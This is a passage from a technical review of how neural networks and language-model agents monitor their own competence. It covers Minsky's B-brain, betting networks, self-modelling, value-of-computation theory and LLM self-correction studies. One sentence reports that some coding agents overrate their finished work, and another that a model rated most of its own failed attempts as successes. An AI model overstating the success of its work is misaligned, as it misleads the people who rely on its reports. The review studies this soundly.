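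The same ignorance can lead B to make mistakes. Adding up a long column of numbers is repetitive, and Minsky accepted that B might mistake it for a pointless loop and interrupt it. B would presumably also miss a wrong date that A gave confidently, since the process that produced it could be orderly. Minsky warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely. He wrote that B could learn its role but didn't specify what signal would teach it.

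By 2005, he had expanded the two parts into six levels. Minsky (2005), in *LEVELS OF MENTAL ACTIVITIES*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, illustrates them with a woman called Joan who is crossing a street:

- Instinctive reactions: she hears a sound and turns her head.
- Learned reactions: she sees a car coming and recognises the danger.
- Deliberation: she weighs crossing against retreating, and sprints across.
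- Reflection: she later reconsiders that decision.
- Self-reflection: she remembers her injured knee and thinks she was reckless.
- Self-conscious reflection: she wonders what her friends would have thought.

Joan misjudged her own competence. She thought the car was unlikely to hit her, but she was assuming that her knee was healthy. Minsky wanted the reflective level to detect wrong predictions, plans that meet obstacles and failures to find needed knowledge, all signs that a system has reached the limits of its abilities. He thought that people use the higher levels mainly when their usual methods fail. He also expected a mind to need several incomplete models of itself, because it could never keep track of all its own details at once.

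An imaginary psychologist in the chapter objects that reflecting is just deliberating about one's deliberations. Minsky agrees that the boundaries between levels are unclear, but replies that an incomplete theory should leave room for expansion. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, though it makes the number of levels very hard to test.

### Critics that debug a program's reasoning

Push Singh turned these ideas into a working program. *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) describes the program as consisting largely of *mental critics*, procedures that recognise a kind of problem and suggest what to do about it. Reactive critics respond to events in the world, deliberative critics reason about the actions they propose, and reflective critics look for faults in that reasoning. Separate "meta-managerial" critics choose a way to think. For example, when an action has an unexpected result, one of them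 makes the program work out why it failed to predict that result.

In the main demonstration, a simulated one-armed robot called Green tries to attach a leg to a table and fails. Green's program determines that Green needs help and has it call another robot, Pink. Pink wrongly infers that Green is trying to take the table apart and starts to remove a leg. Green complains, then tries again while Pink is watching, and Pink lifts the table so that Green can insert the leg. The demonstration includes both monitoring and control, because the program detected that Green could not attach the leg alone and changed its plan.

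However, this scenario used only the lowest three of the program's six layers. The fourth layer was supposed to represent the extent of the system's own abilities and knowledge. Singh also listed learning critics from experience as future work. The program avoided Minsky's Problem of Opacity instead of solving it, because it stored its knowledge as explicit stories and procedures that its other parts could read directly.

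### Networks that bet on other networks

Cleeremans and colleagues built monitors for networks whose knowledge is not explicit. They started from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge that is in a system and knowledge that is available to it. In two simulations, they trained one network to recognise digits and a second to read the first network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output.

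In one simulation, the digit network had 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs. The observing network received only the 5 hidden activations and had to reproduce the state of all 35 units. It learned more slowly at first, but after 50 to 100 passes through the digits, its error had fallen by a larger proportion than the digit network's. The hidden activations therefore contained orderly information about the digit network's state while that network was still fairly poor at its own task.

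In the other simulation, the observing network bet on the digit network's answers. The digit network had 7 inputs, one for each segment of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. The observing network took the activations of those hidden units as input and output a high or low bet. The researchers trained it to bet high when the digit network's answer was right and low when the answer was wrong.

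The digit network improved steadily over 200 passes, but the bets got worse for the first 40 passes before improving. At the worst point, half of the digit network's answers were right and the bets were no better than chance. Before that, the betting network had mostly bet low, which was usually correct because most answers were wrong. Afterwards, it increasingly bet high.

This learning curve does not show that the betting network could tell right answers from wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, always betting high is correct with probability $p$ and always betting low with probability $1-p$. A network that simply used the better of these two constant strategies would be correct with probability

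$$\max(p,\,1-p).$$

This is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, falls to 0.5 when half the answers are right, and rises again towards 1. The bets followed the same pattern. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that around the low point, the betting network stops using its safe strategy and starts searching the hidden activations for a criterion. Telling whether it found one requires comparing its bets on right and wrong answers at the same stage of training.

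### How well did the bets discriminate?

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) gives figures for this comparison. It models experiments in which people answered a question and then bet on their answer. One participant, GY, had blindsight, meaning that he could often locate a stimulus in the blind part of his visual field without being aware of seeing it. With faint stimuli, he was right 74% of the time but bet high on only 18% of trials. In another experiment, people memorised strings of letters and then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden grammar.

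For these two tasks, the design works as follows:

1. A task network learns to reproduce its input, which represents either the position of a stimulus or a string of letters.
2. A *comparator* with fixed connections calculates the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit.
3. A betting network turns a weighted sum of these differences into a high or a low bet.

The researchers simulated faint stimuli by adding noise to the input. In the grammar task, they compared a short training period with a long one, using the long one to simulate people who had been told the rules. A bet counts as advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one.

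| Condition | Task network right | Advantageous bets | AUROC of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 0.64 |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 0.70 |
| Grammar, short training | 72% | 56% | 0.60 |
| Grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 0.70 |

The AUROC values follow from the published percentages. With faint stimuli, high bets accompanied 29 of the 78.5 points of right answers (36.9%) and 2 of the 21.5 points of wrong ones (9.3%), so

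$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.369 - 0.093) \approx 0.64.$$

Pasquali and colleagues' betting network could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent when the stimuli were faint. 94% of its answers with high bets were right, compared with 72% of those with low bets. Pasquali and colleagues describe this betting as at chance level because only 48.5% of the bets were advantageous. The network was too cautious, which is a failure of calibration more than of discrimination.

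The monitoring networks bet too cautiously in every condition. Always betting high would have been advantageous whenever the task network was right, which in the last row would have raised the share of advantageous bets from 65% to 98%. This caution is acceptable in a model of human behaviour because GY was also too cautious. But a developer could not have used these monitors, as they were, to improve on always betting high.

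### Is the betting network only another classifier?

A sceptic could say that a betting network only turns numbers into labels, as a digit network does, and that nothing in it represents the other network as such. Cleeremans and colleagues considered a similar objection to their theory of consciousness, which was that metarepresentations are only more representations and so there is no clear reason they should make a difference. They replied that metarepresentations give a system information about its own internal states. This distinguishes metarepresentations from other representations by what they are about, but any correctness probe would also meet that standard if a developer left it connected to the network.

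Pasquali and colleagues wanted their betting network to do more than match particular patterns to bets. Before the grammar task, they trained it on random patterns, half of which the task network was also learning. They then reset the task network, froze the betting network and switched to letter strings. The betting network still placed high bets disproportionately on right answers, although it had never trained on the grammar. It had therefore learned something more general than which letter strings are hard.

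The ability to judge whether an output matches an input carried over. When a network's task is to reproduce its input, the input is almost the correct answer. The history model's questions do not contain their answers, so this kind of comparator would have nothing useful to compare.

Pasquali and colleagues faced this problem in their third task, in which people choose cards from four decks with different pay-offs. The right choice is not in the input, so the betting network took the task network's hidden units as input and learned from wins and losses. With a low learning rate, its bets lagged behind the improvement in the task network's choices, much as people's bets did. With a high learning rate, its bets kept up. The researchers concede that the knowledge here stays "in" the system, because the betting network depends on the task network's own learning and doesn't represent accuracy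 as such. By that standard, most correctness probes wouldn't give a network knowledge of its own competence either.

The sceptic's question is partly about the meaning of "represent". For practical purposes, it is more informative to test whether a monitor works on unfamiliar tasks and whether something in the system acts on its output. The comparator design partly passes the first test. The simulations did not cover the second, because the bets never changed the task network's answers.

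### A controller that queries another network

In 2015, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design in which one network learns to use another's knowledge. A *world model* learns to predict everything the system observes, including its own actions and rewards. A separate *controller* learns from reward which actions to choose. Earlier designs used a world model to simulate the future step by step. In Schmidhuber's, the controller can send any numbers into the world model and read the resulting activations, and it learns from reward which queries are useful.

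Schmidhuber argues for this design on the grounds that a controller that can query relevant knowledge may need a much shorter program than one that has to contain it. Suppose the shortest controller that can solve a problem alone takes 40 bits to specify, while one that queries the world model takes 15. An exhaustive search would then have $2^{15}$ candidates of that length to try instead of $2^{40}$, or about 33 million times fewer. If the world model contains nothing relevant, the controller can learn to ignore it.

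This directly answers Minsky's claim that other systems cannot access a network's knowledge, because the controller could find queries that work without anyone interpreting the world model's weights. But the controller would store what it learned about querying in its own weights, which would be just as hard for a third system to access. Training on reward should also lead the controller to rely on the world model where that model is accurate, but it would not give either network an explicit estimate of that accuracy. The argument is based on the number of candidates in an exhaustive search, so it does not show that ordinary training would find the short controller.

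### Networks that predict their own activations

A network can also monitor itself without a separate observer. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained classifiers to predict some of their own activations as a side task. The main tasks were recognising handwritten digits, sorting small photographs into ten categories and judging whether film reviews were positive. The researchers added extra outputs for the predictions and trained each network on a combined loss:

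$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here $L_c$ is the loss on the main task, $a_i$ is an activation, $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. Suppose two activations are 0.9 and 0.1 and the network predicts 0.7 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. If $w_s$ is 10, this adds 0.25 to the loss.

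Training can reduce that 0.25 by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The researchers expected the second effect to make the networks simpler. They measured simplicity by the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means more weights are close to zero. They also estimated the *real log canonical threshold*, or RLCT, which roughly measures how many weights matter. They removed the extra outputs before taking either measurement, so that the networks they compared had the same structure.

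The spread of the weights and the RLCT both fell on all three tasks when the networks predicted their own activations. Giving this side task more importance generally reduced the RLCT further, but for the photographs it did not steadily narrow the spread of the weights. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. The two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 hidden units, failed to learn the digits properly when the researchers gave the side task 20 or 50 times its lowest weighting.

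It is doubtful that the simplification comes from self-modelling in particular. Premakumar and colleagues compared their networks with networks that had no side task, so predicting some unrelated set of numbers might have had a similar effect. In the digit networks, the final layer also receives the activations it has to predict, so it could in principle copy them without modelling how they arise.

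The side task also doesn't involve competence. A network could predict all its activations perfectly without having any information about whether it had mistaken a 7 for a 1. A network whose activations never changed would be perfectly predictable but unable to recognise anything.

### Attention schemas

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist and one of Premakumar's co-authors, developed the theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls an *attention schema*. In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a model would help an artificial agent. To catch a moving object, the agent had to follow it with a spotlight of attention. Its attention schema was an additional input representing the spotlight's current position.

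With the schema, the agent learned both to control the spotlight and to catch the object. Without it, the agent learned poorly, although its other inputs contained enough information in principle. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the schema in a trained agent, performance dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the agent used it. But they supplied the schema themselves, so the experiment shows that self-monitoring is useful without showing that a network will develop it on its own.

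According to Premakumar and colleagues, attention schemas help agents modestly when they work alone and much more when they have to cooperate. The researchers suggest that self-modelling makes an agent's internal states more regular and therefore easier for other agents to predict. Their own experiments did not include a second agent, so they did not test this explanation.

### Learning from experiments on oneself

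Minsky thought that a B-brain could experiment on the A-brain. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a similar system, which disables, suppresses or replaces parts of its own network, records how its performance changes, and trains a self-model to predict the effects of changes it has not tried. Robots have used a related method since 2006 to learn the shape of their own bodies and recover from damage.

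Testing one part at a time can be misleading. Suppose that disabling unit A raises the error rate by 1 point, disabling unit B also raises it by 1 point, and disabling both raises it by 20. Each unit looks unimportant because the other can replace it. If $D$ is the damage from a change, the interaction between the two is

$$D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B) = 20 - 1 - 1 = 18.$$

Tomaszewski therefore had the system try pairs of changes as well. He used a synthetic network in which he knew the role of every part, but the self-model had no access to this information. Over 30 runs, increasing the number of pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error on untried changes from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88.

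Shuffling the records so that each change was paired with the wrong effect raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740. The self-model had therefore learned what particular changes do, not just how large the effects usually are. It recognised parts that could stand in for each other but did not reliably recognise parts that only work well together.

The self-model also helped choose how to reorganise the network. It reduced regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available, from 0.38 for random choices to 0.26. But a simple policy based directly on the recorded effects did about as well. In tests on image classifiers, the learned approach chose better repairs than a direct search on one dataset and had no advantage on another.

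This self-model is closer to knowledge of competence than a model of activations or attention is, because it predicts performance. However, it predicts how damage will affect performance on a familiar task, not whether the network will succeed at a new one. The simple policy's good results resemble findings on language models, where a record of past answers can often replace self-assessment.

### Agents that revise how they improve

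A language model working as an *agent*, which plans and carries out a task over many steps, can monitor itself because its work is already in text that it can read. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) divides self-improving agents into those that reflect in words and those that rewrite their own code. In the first group, Reflexion (2023) has an agent write a critique of its mistakes and store it for later attempts. RISE (2024) fine-tunes a model to find and correct its errors over several turns, which puts the skill into the weights.

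Both approaches require a lot of resources. Reflection usually takes many rounds, and an agent that changes its own code needs a complex environment to test the changes. *Learn Like Humans* proposes reducing reflection to a single cycle. A written critique can also be a confabulation. If the history model fails because it confused two treaties but writes that it worked too quickly, it will store the wrong lesson and follow it next time.

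People still design most of the process by which self-improving agents learn. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) calls this *extrinsic* metacognition, because humans do the monitoring and planning. An agent with *intrinsic* metacognition would assess its own learning, update what it knows about its abilities and change its learning plan. The paper compares this to an athlete who plans drills, tracks how many passes succeed and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

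The argument for intrinsic metacognition is that a fixed procedure will stop being suitable as an agent's abilities change. The proposal comes from a position paper, which does not demonstrate that such agents learn better. The argument also depends on how accurately agents assess themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that some coding agents overrate their finished work, and an agent with that bias would presumably stop practising too soon. An agent could avoid this problem and still plan its own learning by relying on outside tests to measure its abilities.

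*Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that go some way towards self-knowledge. They modify their own code, including the code that controls how they make improvements, and produce new versions that the system keeps in an archive. As one series of agents became better at grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, the agents added code to measure their own performance, diagnose faulty behaviour and pass on knowledge to later versions, although nobody had instructed them to.

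The evidence that the agents built monitors comes from a qualitative analysis of the code, which doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the monitors. The agents probably didn't have to invent the idea, since language models learn from large amounts of code in which programmers log results and test for faults. A person can read these monitors, which is an advantage over most others that form without instruction.

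### Building a monitor in or letting one form

The table compares the designs. The row for betting networks covers the versions that read hidden units.

| Design | What it monitors | What does the monitoring | What trains the monitor | What the monitor can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-brain | Activity in the A-brain | A separate part of the brain | Not specified | A's activity and learning |
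| Mental critics | The program's reasoning | Hand-written procedures | Nothing | The method of reasoning |
| Betting network | Hidden activations | A separate network | Whether answers are right or choices win | Only the bet |
| Comparator | Match between input and output | Fixed connections and a betting network | Whether input and output match | Only the bet |
| Querying controller | A world model's responses | The controller | Reward | Queries and actions |
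| Self-prediction | Hidden activations | Extra outputs of the same network | Prediction error | Activations, but only during training |
| Attention schema | Position of the spotlight | An input that researchers supply | Nothing | Where the agent attends |
| Self-experiments | Effects of internal changes | A learned self-model | Measured effects | The network's structure |
| Self-rewriting agent | Its own performance and behaviour | Code the agent writes | Task performance | Its own code |

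Ordinary training can also produce monitors that nobody designed. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma that respond to unknown names and make the model decline to answer. Another Gemma model has features through which it detects injected concepts. Both mechanisms count as monitoring with some control, since they influence what the model writes.

The main advantage of a built-in monitor is that its designer knows where it is and what input it receives. Wilterson and Graziano could test theirs by switching it off, while Ferrando and colleagues first had to search through thousands of directions. A designer can also train a built-in monitor on the property that matters, such as whether answers are right. Training on text rewards a model for representing its own ignorance only to the extent that this helps it predict text. That may be why the "unknown" signal in one Gemma model was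 not specific to the model's own ignorance.

A built-in monitor covers only what its designer thought of. The rest of the network may also learn to ignore it, as Schmidhuber's controller would ignore an unhelpful world model. If the monitor shares weights with the network that does the task, training the monitor can damage the skill it is supposed to track. This happened to the smallest digit-classifying networks of Premakumar and colleagues, and to the language models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on labels alone.

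Developers can also reward a model for accurate self-assessment without adding a separate component. Damani and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. On unfamiliar datasets, their self-assessing model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their separate network did. The two had to judge different answers, which may explain the difference. If the architecture explains it instead, a monitor that shares the task network's weights may generalise better, though it is harder to isolate and test.

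## Does knowledge of competence improve reasoning?

A solver has to decide which method to try, whether to keep going, whether to check an answer, and whether to use a tool or ask for help. Each decision depends partly on what the solver can do. If the history model knew it was weak on the Hanseatic League, it could look up a treaty instead of answering from memory.

A model that checks its answers may do better for reasons other than self-knowledge. Checking uses extra computation, and a few more attempts at the question might help as much. The improvement might also come from judging the question or the answer better, which a separate program could do.

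### The value of another step

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason. It treats each step of thinking as an action with a cost. A step is worth taking when the improvement it is expected to bring to the final decision exceeds that cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula. If $b$ stands for the solver's beliefs now, $b'$ for its beliefs after a computation $c$, and $U(a)$ for the value of an action $a$, the value of the computation is

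$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c).$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a search that always finds the right date lowers the score by 0.1. If the history model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, searching raises the expected score by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the guess has a 95% chance, searching changes the expected score by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model should answer at once. To decide whether to search, the model needs an estimate of how likely its guess is to be right.

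Thinking is also pointless if it can't change the decision, as Liu (1999) notes in a summary of Russell and Wefald's account. Russell and Wefald used a shortcut that assumes the solver will take at most one more step. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) points out that this shortcut tends to make the solver stop too early, because it often takes several steps together to change a decision.

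For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, the solver is 80% sure of one, and each independent check is right 70% of the time. A single contrary check lowers the solver's confidence to 63%, so the solver keeps its answer and the shortcut assigns the check no value. Two contrary checks lower it to 42%, so the solver should switch. Planning for two checks raises the solver's expected accuracy from 80% to 82.6%.

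### When to ask for help

The same theory gives a value for knowing one's own competence. Suppose the history model can pass any question to a helper that is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 0.2 per question passed, so delegating is worth 0.7. On its own, the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half.

| What the model knows | What it does | Average value |
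|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its chances | Attempts every question | 0.625 |
| Its average chance, 62.5% | Delegates every question | 0.70 |
| Its chance on each question | Attempts the first half and delegates the second | 0.825 |

The last figure is the average of 0.95 and 0.7. Knowing its chance on each question is therefore worth 0.125 more per question than knowing only its average chance.

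Real estimates contain mistakes. If the model identifies which kind of question it faces with probability $q$, its average value is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.95q + 0.7(1-q)\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.7q + 0.3(1-q)\right] = 0.5 + 0.325q.$$

With $q = 0.8$ this is 0.76. If $q$ is below about 0.62, the model would do better ignoring its estimates and delegating every question. Calibration matters as well as discrimination. A model that perfectly distinguishes the two kinds of question, but estimates its chance of success on the harder kind at 80%, will attempt every question and earn only 0.625.

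The model doesn't need privileged access to earn 0.825, because a teacher who knew its weak subjects could make the same decisions for it. For the same reason, the gains that Yang and colleagues got by training models to delegate are not by themselves evidence of privileged access.

### Learning how long to reason

De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train language models. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, they rewarded a piece of written reasoning $z$ of length $\ell(z)$ with

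$$R = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the answer and $\gamma$ sets the cost of length. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 has a benefit of about 1.39 before the cost. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 has a benefit of only 0.05. The researchers sampled four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process.

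After five rounds, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 146 tokens per question on average and had a rescaled accuracy of 63.5%. With a similar method that rewarded only right answers, it wrote 215 tokens per question and had a rescaled accuracy of 61.9%. The new method also taught the models to write less on questions they could answer without reasoning, up to 50% less for a smaller Llama model.

This may be knowledge of the tasks more than of the models' own competence. Without reasoning, the models did particularly poorly on school mathematics and logic, so they could have learned only that these subjects need more reasoning. The value of an answer also seems to have little effect on how much models reason about it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues in which the number of points at stake had only a weak effect on how reasoning models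 divided a token budget.

### Stopping once the answer is right

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then keeps reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations how likely each intermediate answer was to be right. They then stopped the reasoning at the first answer whose estimate exceeded a threshold.

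They tested this on competition mathematics with a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model scored 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. Stopping at a threshold of 85% gave a score of 88.2% and used about 24% fewer tokens, while a threshold of 90% lost no accuracy and used 19% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave a score of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens.

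Extra computation can't explain this result, because the model used less computation. The comparison with a fixed stopping point also shows that the probe chose good moments to stop. But the researchers did not compare the probe with an observer who reads the reasoning, and any reader may think an answer is settled when the model keeps repeating it.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, achieved a similar saving using the text. Their method stops the reasoning after a plausible answer appears. It saved 24.5% of the tokens on five sets of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy by up to 2.9%. The two methods were tested on different models and problems, so it isn't clear which is better.

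Kang and colleagues also found why stopping early reduces accuracy so little. In eight reasoning models, over 90% of re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models re-checked more on easier problems, whereas a rational solver would check most where its answer is most doubtful.

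Zhang and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes letting the model itself judge when it has reasoned enough. It also cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, and become more overconfident the longer they reason. A model with this bias would tend to stop reasoning after reaching a wrong answer.

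### Correcting one's own answers

Checking an answer helps only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If its first answers are right with probability $p$, and it fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - ps.$$

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and then changes 5% of those answers to wrong ones loses 4.5 percentage points. It has to fix 45% of its wrong answers to break even, so a strong model needs to be good at telling which of its answers are wrong.

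Language models in 2023 did not improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer, review the answer and answer again, without any outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

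Other researchers had reported large gains, but they had used the correct answers to stop a model as soon as it was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing after its first answer would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so two guesses among the remaining four would correct half of its wrong answers on average, raising its score to 87.9%.

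Some other gains came from extra computation. When copies of a GPT-3.5 model debated school mathematics problems, they scored 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

The main difficulty seems to have been finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could fix an error once someone showed them where it was. Training can help. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports that models without special training often changed right answers to wrong ones when asked to reflect, and that reinforcement learning on their own attempts at correction taught them to improve their answers.

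Some models can correct errors in their output but rarely do so without a cue. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models recover from errors placed in their own output. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases. Adding the word "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% the model scored with reasoning on. But every test case contained an error, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell when an answer needs checking.

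d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens when models reconsider without being told to. They searched more than a million pieces of reasoning for places where a model dropped one approach for another, and found such changes in about 6%. A small Qwen model solved 14% of mathematics problems when it changed its approach and 33% when it didn't. Part of this gap arises because models struggle with hard problems, but changes still went with lower accuracy, by about 8 points, when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

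The researchers then ran the model again with an instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and it fixed about two answers for each one it spoiled. A fresh attempt without the instruction would have scored the same as the first on average, so the instruction or the extra reasoning must have helped. The model's self-knowledge did not cause this gain, since the researchers made it reconsider every time. But the gain was larger where the model's token probabilities showed the most uncertainty, so those probabilities could help determine when to reconsider.

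More recent models get better results on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without feedback. One task was to choose which variables in a logical formula should be true to make the whole formula true. Such a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The table shows the shares of all answers that two of the models changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

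| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5: spoiled | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: fixed | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 17.9% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
| Expert exam questions | 11.0% | 8.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |

The success on formulas comes from checking answers reliably. Substituting the values shows whether a formula is true, so the model needs no information about its own abilities. Across puzzle types, the average gain also tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

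Haiku's small gain on the exam is even weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Only 11.0% of its first answers were right, and it changed about three quarters of those correct answers. Because most of its first answers were wrong, even indiscriminate changes would have fixed some of them.

Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger reasoning model, improved from 97% to 100% on the formulas but only from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open puzzles. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as a majority vote, so extra computation could explain part of the gains.

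### Spending computation where it helps

A system with many questions to answer must also decide how to divide its computation among them. If a model solves a question with probability $\gamma$ on each independent attempt, the chance that attempt number $k+1$ is the first to succeed is

$$(1-\gamma)^k\,\gamma.$$

A second attempt therefore adds 9 percentage points to the chance of having a right answer if $\gamma$ is 0.9, 21 points if it is 0.3, and only 1 point if it is 0.01. The system should use the most compute on questions that are hard but that it still has a realistic chance of answering correctly.

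*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) divides computation among questions using a small separate network that predicts how hard each one is for the model. It reports better results than dividing the same amount of computation equally. Because the total was fixed, the gain came from the predictions, but the separate network made them, not the model itself.

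*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) uses the results of early attempts, rather than predictions made in advance, to decide which questions need more compute. This requires some way of recognising a success. Both approaches can waste compute if the estimates are poor. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that a system may then use too much on easy questions and give up too soon on hard ones.

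More attempts are useful only if something can pick out a good one. Suvarna and colleagues separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the model that judges them. They had Qwen3.5-9B make 32 attempts at each task in their easier benchmark, then had different models each choose the most promising of those 32.

| Who chose the attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
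| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B, a similar model | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a much larger model | 64.6% |
| A perfect judge | 85.0% |

With Qwen judging its own work, the extra attempts raised its score by about 12 points. A better judge added another 10 points without any further attempts, and a model of similar size judged Qwen's work about as well as Qwen did. On one task in the harder benchmark, Qwen succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

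### Choosing methods, tools and searches

To choose between methods, a solver needs to know how likely each is to work on a given problem. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) describes a system that selects tools and reasoning strategies for each mathematics problem, while a separate *process reward model* scores its reasoning. The system did better than one that divided extra computation evenly. When the strategy was fixed, using the scores to choose among attempts helped only a little, so the choice of strategy mattered. The gains were smaller on the hardest problems, where the scores were less reliable. As in Suvarna and colleagues' test, the benefit depended on the quality of the judge, here the reward model.

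Deciding whether to search is like deciding whether to delegate. The history model should search when doing so raises its chance of a right answer enough to justify the search. But models recall far more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so an outsider could make many of these decisions well with a simple rule, such as searching whenever a name is obscure. To show that self-knowledge improves searching, a model would have to answer more questions correctly when it chooses its own searches than when it follows this rule, with the same number of searches.

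A system can also learn from its own record which methods work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes Meta-Reasoner, which decides while working on a problem whether to continue, backtrack, switch strategies or restart. It uses a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns from past rewards which option tends to work in which situation. This partly avoids Minsky's problem of assigning credit to ideas inside a network, because the bandit assigns credit to a few strategies that the designer has already separated and named.

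Such a record is only as reliable as its judgements of which answers were right. Huang and colleagues criticise several methods for relying on the correct answers, including Reflexion, in which an agent stores critiques of its mistakes. They tested GPT-4 with Reflexion's prompt on 100 questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when they used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising. When it had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds.
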